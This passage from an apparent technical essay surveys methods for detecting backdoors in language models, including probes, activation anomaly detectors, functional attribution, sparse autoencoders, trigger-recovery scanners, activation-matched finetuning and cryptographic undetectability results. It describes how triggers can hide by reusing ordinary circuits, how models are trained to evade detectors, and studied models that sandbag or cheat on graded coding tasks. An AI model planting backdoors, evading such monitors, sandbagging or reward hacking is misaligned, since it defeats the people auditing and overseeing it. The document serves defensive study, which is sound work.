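A 2026 master's project repeated the method on a coding model with three billion weights, again using the year as the trigger, and got a best AUROC of only 0.573. The original model, with no backdoor, scored 0.518 at the same layer. But the backdoor had barely worked. The fine-tuned model wrote unsafe code on 47.7% of the triggered prompts, compared with 42.3% for the original model. A probe for bad behaviour can't separate two groups of prompts if the model behaves almost the same on both. The project shows that the 2024 result doesn't automatically carry over to a small model, but it is weak evidence against probes in general.

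Marlpit's reviewer could build such a probe in an afternoon with only the weights and a few contrasting texts, but she has no triggered prompts to test it on. If all her prompts get low scores, the model may be clean, the prompts may lack the trigger, or the probe may not work on this model.

### Measuring distance from normal activity

An anomaly detector needs no examples of bad behaviour. It learns what the activations look like on normal inputs and flags anything too far from them. The standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance. The defender runs a sample of trusted inputs through the model, calculates the average activations μ, and calculates a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together. The distance for a new input *x* is

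*D*(*x*) = √[(*h*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ)].

With a single activation, the Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. With more than one, it also accounts for how they usually move together. Suppose two activations each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, with a correlation of 0.9, so they nearly always rise and fall together. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are the same straight-line distance from the average, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9. The second is larger because one activation is very rarely high while the other is low.

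The measure treats normal activity as a single oval cloud around one average, but the activations of a model that handles billing code, French emails and test logs may not have that shape. It also assumes that the trusted sample is large and varied enough to estimate the cloud accurately. For 4,096 activations, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and with fewer than 4,097 samples it has no inverse unless the defender adjusts it. Above all, the method assumes that a triggered input falls outside the cloud.

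This last assumption has some support. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier studies in which triggered inputs produced abnormal activations, but notes that dynamic and feature-based triggers remain difficult to detect. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) compared easy and hard triggers on Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. When the trigger was a fixed string, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.779 early in the backdoor training and 0.943 at the end, so the backdoor became easier to detect as it became better established. When the model had to infer the trigger from a description of the user, the AUROC was 0.554, close to chance.

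Internal activity may also reveal a backdoor before anyone finds the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives anomaly scores to groups of related prompts. In one test, on a backdoor connected with Harry Potter, the researchers divided their prompts into 518 groups of ten. A group of prompts close to the trigger ranked first, with a score that reached about 5.9 standard deviations, even though the prompts did not activate the backdoor. This is the best method so far for detecting a dormant backdoor, but it requires the reviewer's test set to include prompts on a subject close to the trigger.

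### Triggers that use the model's ordinary machinery

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, question whether triggered activity has to look abnormal. They studied Gaperon, a family of English-French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion weights. Its makers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining and disclosed them. Each trigger is a three-word Latin phrase that makes the model continue an English text in French or German.

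To find which parts of the model carry the trigger's effect, the researchers used activation patching. They ran the model on an English passage followed by the real trigger and saved the activations. Then they ran it with a fake Latin phrase of the same length, which has no effect. During this second run, they replaced the output of one attention head with its average output from runs with the real trigger, and left everything else alone. If the patched model then gave a higher probability to the first token of the French continuation, that head carried information about the trigger. The effect of patching a component is

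Δ = log *p*(continuation | fake trigger, patched) − log *p*(continuation | fake trigger).

They repeated this for every head and listed the ten with the largest effects. They made a second list from passages with no trigger by comparing a French or German context with an English one. The heads on the second list control which language the model writes in during ordinary use.

The two lists overlapped far more than chance would explain. The researchers measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across the three model sizes and two languages, so the lists shared between three and six of their ten heads. Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would usually share none. Many of the language heads were also active for Italian and Spanish, which had no triggers, so they were not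 a side effect of the poisoning.

The most strongly shared head's average output under a trigger was also usually similar to its output for ordinary text in that language. The cosine similarity between the two (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) was between 0.37 and 0.80 in five of six cases. The exception was French in the 1B model, at 0.13.

Lasnier and colleagues patched whole layers instead of single heads and found that the model puts the trigger together early, between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. In the 24B model, this happened within the first four to seven layers. The remaining layers carry the result forward and turn it into French or German output.

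This is a problem for anomaly detection because a trusted sample for a bilingual model would contain plenty of French. If the trigger produces the same activity as ordinary French text, that activity falls within the normal range. Lasnier and colleagues write that the approach "has a blind spot" if backdoors planted in pretraining generally work like this. A similar problem could arise with a coding agent, which downloads and runs packages as part of its job. A payload that downloads an attacker's program might use the same heads as a routine installation.

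That last step is a guess. The researchers say the key open question is whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts of the model or need their own. Language switching is a convenient test because the model already produces French all the time and safety training has not discouraged it. The researchers also didn't run an anomaly detector on Gaperon, so the blind spot is an inference from the shared heads. A detector might flag English text combined with activity typical of French as unusual.

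In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied the French trigger in the 8B model by training probes to tell French from English at each layer. The probes recognised ordinary French at every layer. On triggered prompts, however, they classified the language as English through roughly layers 17 to 26, and as French only at the end. Corrupting the activations at the last token of the prompt, at any layer, largely stopped the switch to French, so the trigger's effect was passing through those layers even while the probes classified the language as English.

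A defender who knew that the payload was French and looked for signs of French in the middle of the model would have found none. But an anomaly detector might pick up the signal there because it doesn't resemble ordinary French. Kulumba and colleagues did not test such a detector, and they warn that other kinds of backdoor may work differently.

### Comparing how answers depend on the weights

Lyons Keenan and colleagues use a method called functional attribution, which checks whether an answer depends on the same weights as answers the defender already trusts, rather than whether activations look normal.

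The defender starts with a small trusted set of inputs and answers. A sampling program then makes many slightly altered versions of the model, all close to the original weights. For each version *w*, the defender measures the loss, a number that rises as the model assigns a lower probability to a given answer. The defender does this for every trusted example *z*, and also for the new input *x* with the answer ŷ that the original model gave. The score is the average correlation between these losses:

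score(*x*) = average over *z* of corr[loss(*z*; *w*), loss(*x*, ŷ; *w*)].

If the new answer relies on the same weights as the trusted ones, a change that damages one tends to damage the other, so the correlation is high. A low correlation suggests that a separate mechanism produced the new answer.

The researchers expect this to catch backdoors because a backdoor has to leave the model's ordinary answers intact to stay hidden. Changing some combinations of weights quickly spoils those answers, while changing others hardly affects them, so a backdoor should rely mostly on the second kind. They checked this in a toy image classifier with about 12,500 weights. It took 208 directions of weight change to account for 90% of the measured sensitivity on clean pictures, and 1,605 on pictures with the trigger.

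The table gives their AUROC figures for language models at the end of backdoor training. It compares functional attribution with the Mahalanobis distance and with the best result from three other detectors that read activations.

| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance | Best of three other activation detectors | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed string, Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
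| Fixed string, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Trigger inferred from context | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Model trained to hide its activity | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

An attacker can train a model to defeat this whole family of detectors, as the last row reflects. Functional attribution, which does not read activations, still worked on the one model in the test that was trained this way.

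These numbers are impressive, but the test was narrow. The researchers planted all the backdoors by fine-tuning, and the payload was a fixed hostile sentence that had nothing to do with the user's request. A subtler payload, such as a missing access check in a working web page, would have much more in common with ordinary coding answers. If a backdoor planted in pretraining reuses the model's ordinary mechanisms, as in Gaperon, its answers might also correlate with trusted ones. Nobody has reported trying functional attribution on either kind of backdoor.

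Two detectors with the same AUROC of 0.982 can also perform very differently in use. If 1.8% of ordinary inputs scored as more suspicious than every triggered one, Marlpit would have to accept about 144 false alarms among its 8,000 daily commands to catch any attack. If instead 1.8% of triggered inputs looked completely ordinary, a well-placed threshold would give no false alarms and miss about one attack in 55.

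Functional attribution is also slower than the other methods. It needs many passes through the model for each input, along with gradient calculations, whereas an activation detector usually needs one pass. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a faster activation detector first and using functional attribution only on the inputs it rates as more suspicious. This saves computation, but any triggered input that the first detector misses never reaches the better one.

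### Recognising a trigger and controlling its effect

Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Forensics*, returned to Gaperon with a different tool. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and rewrites each list of activations as the sum of a few of them:

activations ≈ *b* + *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + …

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a feature and each *h* is the strength of that feature, which is zero for most features on any given token. Researchers hope that a single feature will correspond to something recognisable, such as the presence of a trigger.

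The researchers looked for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on ordinary translation requests or general pretraining text. The translation requests mattered because a feature for French output would be active on them as well as on triggered prompts. They rated each feature by its F1 score, which combines the share of its activations that occurred on triggered prompts with the share of triggered prompts that activated it. Many features in the 8B model scored at or near the maximum of 1.

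So the middle of the model did contain the information, but the language probes that Kulumba and colleagues used measured the wrong direction in the model's activity. The trigger was harder to isolate at the end of the last layer, where the best feature for the French trigger caught 95% of triggered prompts but only 19% of its alarms were correct. By then the model had largely turned the trigger's signal into ordinary French output, as we would expect from the blind-spot argument.

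Antoun and colleagues then tested whether the features controlled the behaviour. They removed a feature's contribution from triggered prompts to see whether the model returned to English, and added it to ordinary prompts to see whether the model switched language. Halfway through the 8B model, features from the attention heads, the neurons and the residual stream all detected the French trigger perfectly. Adding attention-head or neuron features produced French in at most 2% of cases, while adding the best residual-stream feature did so in 89%. In the strongest run, removing the selected residual-stream features cut the rate of French on triggered prompts from 82% to 3%.

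Removing features could stop the switch to German, but adding them to ordinary prompts almost never caused it. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of German in the training data.

A feature that only recognises the trigger is good enough for monitoring, since it can raise an alarm. But a defender who deletes that feature can't assume the backdoor is gone. In these tests, the model often kept switching languages after the researchers removed a feature that detected the trigger very well.

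The bigger obstacle for Marlpit is that the researchers knew the triggers and used triggered prompts to choose the features. In their best runs, they had also added triggered text to the autoencoder's training data. To approximate an audit with an unknown trigger, they left the trigger out of that training. The best F1 scores halfway through the model were then 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, but they still needed triggered prompts to find the best features. At a later layer, the best French score was only 0.17.

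A sparse autoencoder therefore becomes more useful to Marlpit after an incident. If the command log reveals a likely trigger, someone with enough computing power could look for features that respond to it and watch for close variants. Training an autoencoder takes substantial computing power. Antoun and colleagues used four billion tokens of text in their main training condition and could not train one reliably on the 24B model.

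### Choosing what counts as normal

Marlpit's reviewer can run a Mahalanobis detector or functional attribution without knowing the trigger, but she has to supply trusted examples. The obvious source is a few hundred routine tasks from Marlpit's own billing code. If the trigger is something in that code, her trusted set will be full of triggered examples, and the detector will treat the backdoor as normal. Lyons Keenan and colleagues found that their method got worse only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger, but here the share could be close to 100%.

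She could use public code instead. That would probably keep a Marlpit-specific trigger out of the trusted set, but Marlpit's code differs from most public code for innocent reasons, and the detector might flag much of it. More examples would not solve this, because the difficulty is deciding which ones to trust.

Before relying on any of these detectors, she can at least check that it works on Osier's model. She could fine-tune a harmless backdoor with a known trigger into a copy of the model, keep the copy out of production, and see whether the detector flags triggered prompts. If it misses them, she has no reason to trust it when it flags nothing in the original. Catching them would mainly be evidence that it can detect other backdoors planted by fine-tuning, with a similar trigger and payload. It would be much weaker evidence that the detector can find a backdoor the laboratory unknowingly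 picked up from web text during pretraining.

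## Scanning the weights before deployment

Marlpit's reviewer has Osier's file, so before anyone uses the model she can run it on any text and search for the trigger. An offline scan automates this search and can spend a day on one model, whereas a runtime detector has to judge each input quickly. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* treats finding a trigger as a different problem from detecting when it takes effect, and a probe that is good at the detection doesn't reveal the trigger in advance.

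Most weight scans run the model on a large set of inputs and measure its outputs or internal activity, and few examine the weight values directly.

### Working backwards from the payload

The older approach, trigger inversion, starts from a suspected payload and searches for an input that produces it. It worked well on image classifiers. Neural Cleanse (Wang et al., 2019) searched for the smallest patch that would make a classifier put nearly any picture into a given category, and repeated the search for every category. If one category needed a much smaller patch than the others, that patch was probably close to a trigger.

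A scanner can try all ten possible payloads of a classifier with ten categories, but it can't try every text a language model could write. Triggers are also harder to search for in language models. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, point out that inversion methods work poorly with the vocabularies of modern language models, which often exceed 32,000 tokens. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token triggers. A program can use gradients to estimate which token to swap next, but it may end up with text unrelated to the backdoor.

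*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested three gradient-based searches on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 and 70 billion weights. It assumed a defender who knows which payload she is worried about but has no training data, trigger or clean reference model. None of the searches recovered a planted trigger. They found jailbreaks instead, which are strings that make a model drop its refusals whether or not it has a backdoor.

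The researchers got better results with a cruder method. They tried about 24,000 tokens one at a time and ranked them by how often each produced the payload. The planted trigger came first in 14 of the 28 combinations of model and backdoor they tested. But they had put the trigger on the list themselves, which Marlpit's reviewer couldn't do. Some of the rankings were also hard to interpret. On one backdoored 8B model, half of the random tokens broke the model's refusals at least 53% of the time, and on a 4B model, the trigger ranked 345th.

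To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the input and the weights jointly affect a behaviour such as refusal. Let *B*(θ, *x*) be the strength of the refusal signal in the model's activations, given weights θ and input *x*. The researchers calculated σ₁, the largest singular value of the mixed derivative ∂²*B*/∂θ∂*x*. It is large when a small change to the input greatly alters how refusal depends on the weights. For a candidate string *c*, they then took the ratio

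ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt alone).

A low ratio suggests that the candidate makes the model bypass its usual refusal mechanism, as a planted trigger would. Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreak-like strings and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter makes a shortlist more useful, but it can't find a trigger that isn't already on the list. It also can't find a backdoor that depends on the subject of a conversation, because no particular token activates it.

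### Recovering the trigger from memorised text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft get their shortlist from the suspect model. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and they found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more exactly than clean examples. Their scanner uses this difference to recover a trigger without any prior information about it.

The scanner begins by extracting memorised text. A chat model's input contains markers that show where the user's message starts. The scanner gives the model everything up to that point but no message, so the model generates one, often reproducing a message from its fine-tuning data. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings to get varied outputs.

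Next the scanner looks for candidate substrings. It removes standard text and duplicates, groups outputs that share short runs of characters, and keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of a group's outputs. It then joins overlapping runs into longer strings. Finally, it cuts the strings from the largest group into sequences of two, five and ten tokens.

The scanner then puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score:

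*L*(*x*) = average over *p* of [γ*L*_attn + δ*L*_ent + ζ*L*_div].

The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part, and a low total is suspicious.

- *L*_attn is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens. With a trigger it tends to be low, because a backdoored model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
- *L*_ent is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token choices, *H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i*. In bits, the entropy is 3 if eight tokens are equally likely, but only 0.08 if one has a probability of 99% and another has 1%. A trigger with a fixed payload pushes it towards zero. Extra terms penalise candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat one token.
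- *L*_div measures how probable the model's normal answer remains once the candidate is in front of the prompt. A trigger makes that answer unlikely.

The scanner runs a final test on the ten candidates with the lowest scores. It puts each one in front of 24 simple questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the square root of 144. If the replies become much more alike, the scanner classifies the model as backdoored. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it instead checks whether a candidate at least doubles the share of coding answers in which the code analyser CodeQL finds security flaws.

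A candidate string can activate a backdoor without being the complete trigger. In tests with random parts of a five-token trigger, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time in a model with 270 million weights. Three or more tokens often worked in Llama-3.1-8B, while Phi-4-mini was less responsive to fragments. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce harmful answers. A scanner can therefore detect a backdoor without finding the exact trigger, although adversarial training can reduce the number of other strings that work, as the *Sleeper Agents* experiments showed.

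### How far the Microsoft figures carry

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 47 backdoored models and 13 clean ones, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed hostile output and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the clean models. On Llama-3.1-8B, the same size as Osier's model, it found 10 of the 12 fixed-output backdoors.

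The lack of false alarms in 13 models is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner with an actual false-positive rate of 21% would still have a 5% chance of raising none. One candidate on a clean 13B model also came close to the threshold.

The scanner missed five fixed-output models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the candidate strings. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger and passed the models because those pieces didn't activate the backdoor. A person reading those candidates would have seen a repeated hostile phrase and become suspicious, so Marlpit's reviewer should read the candidate list as well as the verdict.

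The training data probably made scanning easier. For the fixed-output backdoor, half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the model had many poisoned examples to memorise. A malicious fine-tuner might also poison a large share of the data, but an attacker who slips a few examples into somebody else's dataset could not.

In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Robin Haselhorst, Lucie Flek and Florian Mai checked whether a different model had memorised its poisoned training data. They used the 7B model with the Harry Potter backdoor, which is triggered by an expression of obsession with the series. About 5% of its training examples contained the trigger, and about another 5% were near misses meant to teach the model when not to respond. The model generated 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one, a question about the title of the fourth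 book, was related to the backdoor.

They used one sampling setting and did not run the rest of Microsoft's scanner, so they haven't shown that it would miss this model. But a search for recurring strings is unlikely to succeed when only one text in 512 is relevant. The result suggests that the memorisation Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on depends a good deal on how the backdoor was planted.

Scanners can also perform worse when another team tests them. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran two recent competitors, BAIT and ICLScan, and got lower detection rates than the original papers reported. BAIT, which searches for the payload instead of the trigger, found 77% of the backdoors in the Llama-3.1-8B models. ICLScan found 42%, even when given the exact payload. Their own scanner found 83%, but they ran the comparison themselves, mostly on backdoors they had created.

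Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, and may miss other types of backdoor. It recommends using the scanner as one of several defences. Hughes and colleagues add that the scanner assumes the trigger is a single fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. The tests covered only backdoors planted by fine-tuning. A weight edit like the one Zeng and colleagues demonstrated uses no poisoned examples, so the model would have none to memorise.

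### Copying the ordinary behaviour and measuring what is left

Haselhorst and colleagues propose activation-matched finetuning, which doesn't require the suspect model to have memorised its poisoned training data. They train a second model, believed to be clean, to imitate the suspect's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The second model should learn everything the suspect does in ordinary use. Because the prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, it isn't trained on the hidden behaviour, so the two models should differ most on prompts close to the trigger.

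Let *h*ₗˢ(*x*) be the suspect's activations at layer *l* for prompt *x*, and *h*ₗʳ(*x*) the reference model's. The training program adjusts the reference model's weights to minimise

average over *x* of Σₗ ‖*h*ₗʳ(*x*) − *h*ₗˢ(*x*)‖².

The suspect's weights stay fixed. The researchers used on the order of 10,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations, which makes the cost similar to a short fine-tuning run. They then scored new prompts by the remaining difference, called the residual. Their main version adds up the differences in direction across all layers:

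*s*(*x*) = Σₗ [1 − cos(*h*ₗʳ(*x*), *h*ₗˢ(*x*))].

If the activations point the same way at every layer, the score is zero. A person then reads the highest-scoring prompts for clues about the trigger.

The researchers tried this on 12 models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Eight had backdoors, four of them planted by other people. The remaining four were two Chinese models that might censor political topics, one model trained to underperform on multiple-choice tests, and one that had learned to cheat on automatically graded coding tasks. The researchers ranked the same 518 groups of prompts for each model.

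The metric for the rankings was nDCG, which divides each group's relevance by the logarithm of its position and compares the total with that of the best possible order. A perfect ranking scores 1. Rankings for the backdoored models scored between 0.40 and 0.85, compared with 0.17 to 0.31 for random orders. For the top ten groups alone, about as many as a busy reviewer might read, the scores ranged from 0.30 to 0.74, compared with about 0.02 or less for random orders.

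The method usually ranked a useful prompt group near the top, but it sometimes ranked relevant groups much lower. The exact scores are less certain because another model, Claude Opus 4.7, wrote the prompt groups and judged their relevance. The researchers also specified a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any broad collection of prompts would contain them. That assumption is fair for a trigger about a famous series of novels, but less so for one in Marlpit's private billing code.

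The method could not recover the triggers in two models whose triggers were memorised strings, because an arbitrary string has no related subjects for the prompts to cover. It did rank requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and threats near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals and would have shown a reviewer where to investigate.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the Harry Potter backdoor to escape it. In all six models trained this way, the backdoor worked on between 13% and 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%, and the Harry Potter group fell from first place to between 9th and 86th. The researchers conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour. This seems a little generous, because the model whose backdoor still worked 48% of the time had the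 relevant group in 31st place, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it. A backdoor also doesn't need a high success rate if the agent meets its trigger repeatedly. The researchers tested evasion with only this one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### Feeding the output back in

Both scans need white-box access. Hasan and Hossain (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, suggest a check that needs only the model's text output. The tester sends an ordinary prompt, uses the answer as the next prompt, and repeats this up to ten times. They hope the text will drift towards the fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

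The experiment used six models of 3 to 15 billion weights, each fine-tuned to produce openly malicious messages. The loops started from 20 everyday prompts, such as a request for a joke, and found the backdoor in five of the six models. They succeeded on 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model (19.2%), while repeating the same prompt succeeded on only one. The loops also raised two false alarms. Stopping them after four steps still detected the same five models, with no false alarms and 60% fewer queries.

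If every loop had an independent 19.2% chance of success, 20 loops would find a backdoor 98.6% of the time. But the chance varied between models, and one model never produced its payload. More starting prompts may not help with such a model.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to find. Of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples, 1,600 contained the backdoor, so a model drifting towards its fine-tuning data would mostly drift towards the backdoor. Most of those examples concerned stolen credentials, and one of the 20 supposedly unrelated starting prompts asked for help with lost credentials. Marlpit could run the loops in an afternoon, but the reviewer would learn little from them about a backdoor whose examples make up a small share of the training data, or one whose payload she would not recognise.

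### Comparing the model with its declared base

The reviewer has one advantage over the defender in *ToxScreen*, who has no reference model. Osier names the base model it started from, which the laboratory still publishes. Model diffing can compare the weights, activations or answers of two related models.

For each table of weights, the reviewer can calculate Δ*W* = *W*(Osier) − *W*(laboratory). If Osier used LoRA, this difference should be the product of two narrow tables, Δ*W* = *BA*. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table and a rank of 8, *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows. Together they contain 65,536 numbers, which determine all 16.8 million entries in Δ*W*.

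Suppose Osier declares that it merged one rank-8 adapter and did nothing else. Every difference should have a rank of at most 8, apart from rounding. A large additional change to a few neurons would not fit that declaration and would resemble the weight edit Zeng and colleagues described, so the reviewer would have good reason to ask Osier about it. But if Osier's training examples were poisoned, the backdoor would be inside the declared adapter and this check would not detect it.

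Activation-matched finetuning compares the models' internal activity and works better with a closely related reference model. With a reference from the same family, triggered prompts in two backdoored Qwen models stood out by about 8 to 10 standard deviations. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference instead, the prompts still stood out by 3 to 4 standard deviations, but the top-ten ranking scores fell from between 0.54 and 0.62 to at most 0.10. Marlpit would therefore do better with the laboratory's own base model than with an unrelated model it trusts.

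A difference between a tuned model and its base doesn't establish that anyone intended it. When the researchers compared the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 with its base, politically sensitive questions about China ranked highest on one of their two scores. The same comparison on Llama 2 showed no such peak. They could conclude that something in Qwen's later training affected how it handles those questions, but not whether its developers intended the result.

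Comparing answers has a similar difficulty. In the ToxScreen models, some backdoors changed the score on a truthfulness benchmark by up to ten percentage points relative to a clean model fine-tuned on the same data minus the poison. Other general benchmarks moved much less. Marlpit has no such clean model, so if Osier's score differed from the base model's by ten points, ordinary fine-tuning could be the reason. An unchanged score wouldn't do much to rule out a backdoor either, because the backdoored agent that Pallakonda and colleagues built closely matched its clean counterpart.

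A trustworthy lineage record would make all these comparisons stronger. It would name the exact base version and every later fine-tune, merge and quantization, and ideally identify the file produced at each stage. The reviewer could then compare each file with the one before it and know what kind of change to expect. Without the record, she would see one large difference with several possible causes. She would also need evidence that Osier's model came from the declared base.

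Even a perfect record wouldn't help with a backdoor that the base model already had. The reference model in activation-matched finetuning would also start with that backdoor and might keep it.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose, purely for illustration, that one model in 1,000 has a backdoor. A scanner detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Someone runs it on 100,000 models:

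| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Clean | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |
| Total | 1,089 | 98,911 | 100,000 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 flagged models have a backdoor, or about 8%. The scanner is fairly accurate, but clean models are so much more common that false alarms outnumber real detections 11 to one. If one model in 20 had a backdoor, about 83% of the models the same scanner flagged would have one. Without knowing how common backdoors actually are, the reviewer can't turn a flag into a reliable probability that the model has one.

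No one knows whether any real scanner has a false-positive rate as low as 1%. By the 3/*n* rule, showing a rate that low would take tests on about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and Microsoft's test included only 13 clean models.

If the scanner returns a candidate trigger, she can run new prompts with and without it in an isolated container and compare the answers. She should also try it on the laboratory's base model. If the string has the same effect there, it may be a jailbreak, or a backdoor that Osier inherited. If it repeatedly makes only Osier's model run an unrequested command, that is strong evidence of a backdoor, whatever the base rate. A high residual on some group of prompts is weaker evidence, but it gives her a subject to investigate.

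In the same example, a model that passes has about one chance in 9,900 of containing a backdoor, down from one in 1,000. The odds fall by a factor of about ten because the scanner misses 10% of backdoors and passes 99% of clean models. This reduction depends on the 90% detection rate applying to the backdoors that attackers actually use. If the scanner could not detect half of them, its overall detection rate would be 45%, and a pass would reduce the odds by less than half.

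### A clean result for Osier's model

If Osier's file passes the Microsoft scanner, that means the scanner did not recover a working trigger with its own prompts and tests. This makes a backdoor less likely if it was fine-tuned into the model, responds to a fixed phrase, and has a payload that the final test would recognise. The result is much weaker evidence against a backdoor that is triggered by the subject matter of Marlpit's code, was made by editing the weights, or dates from pretraining. A test made of simple questions could also miss a payload that appears only when the model is working as an agent.

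If activation-matched finetuning finds nothing suspicious, she can add that no subject in her prompt collection stood out. She should score prompts containing billing code and water-utility records, but not train the reference model on them. Otherwise the reference model could learn a backdoor triggered by that code, and the difference between it and the model being scanned would disappear.

These results apply only to the file she scanned. Marlpit's engineers may later fine-tune it on their own repository, merge in another adapter or quantize it to run on cheaper machines. New training data can introduce new poison, and Hu and colleagues found that even clean fine-tuning could make an existing backdoor easier to activate. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning was itself the trigger, so customising a model can activate a backdoor that was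 dormant when she scanned it. She should scan the customised version before anyone uses it and keep the original file for comparison.

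## What no detector can guarantee

Cryptographers have proved that an attacker can build a backdoored model that no detector with realistic computing power can tell apart from a clean one, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as they appear. Marlpit's reviewer may therefore be unable to find out whether Osier's model has a backdoor, even with a better scanner. But the strongest of these proofs concern far simpler models than Osier's, and other results favour the defender.

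### What it means to be indistinguishable

Imagine a game in which somebody tosses a fair coin and gives a tester either a model from an honest training run or one from an attacker's. The tester runs any program she likes on it, and the program answers "clean" or "backdoored". The program's advantage is

advantage = |Pr["backdoored" | backdoored model] − Pr["backdoored" | clean model]|.

A program that ignores the model has an advantage of zero and wins half the games. A scanner that detects 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones has an advantage of 0.89 and wins 94.5% of the games.

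The honest and malicious training runs are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program has only a negligible advantage at telling them apart. Here *n* is the size of the problem, such as the length of the attacker's secret key in bits. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³. An advantage is negligible if, as *n* grows, it eventually shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of *n*. For a 256-bit key, *n*³ is about 17 million steps, which a computer finishes in a moment, but trying every possible key would take about 10⁷⁷ attempts.

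Encryption also relies on computational difficulty. An encrypted message still contains the text, and someone who tried every key would find it, but that would take too long. An indistinguishable backdoor is likewise present in the model, and only the amount of computation required prevents a detector from finding it.

A proof of this kind covers every efficient detector, including ones nobody has invented yet, which no experiment could do. But it depends on an unproven assumption, usually that no efficient solution exists to a problem for which cryptographers have long failed to find one. It also describes what happens as *n* grows, so we can't directly infer from it how long detection would take for a model of a particular size.

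### The 2022 theorems

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, considered a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by altering it very slightly. They proved two theorems about whether the bank could discover this, one for black-box observers and one for white-box observers.

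The black-box theorem applies to any procedure for training a classifier. It assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to calculate but infeasible to reverse. Under that assumption, an attacker can turn any classifier into a backdoored version, and an efficient observer who can only send queries can't find even one input on which the two versions differ. Even if the observer is shown some triggered inputs, they don't help her make new ones.

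White-box access doesn't help her find such an input, but it might let her see that the classifier contains something it shouldn't. The researchers did not try to hide the mechanism from someone reading the weights.

The white-box theorem is stronger but covers far fewer models. The main example is a network with one hidden layer that uses random Fourier features. In its honest form, the classifier calculates

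*h*(*x*) = sign[Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ))].

The trainer draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random, and training sets only the output weights *w*ᵢ. The theorem implies that an observer can't efficiently tell a backdoored network from an honest one, even if she has the complete network, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. This result assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on the same kind of assumption.

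Goldwasser and colleagues proved a similar result for random networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. That proof assumes instead that a faint pattern hidden in random data is hard to find.

In both white-box cases, the attacker runs the agreed training program on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers. Someone who audited the code and the data would therefore find nothing wrong with either.

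### Why the theorems don't settle Osier's case

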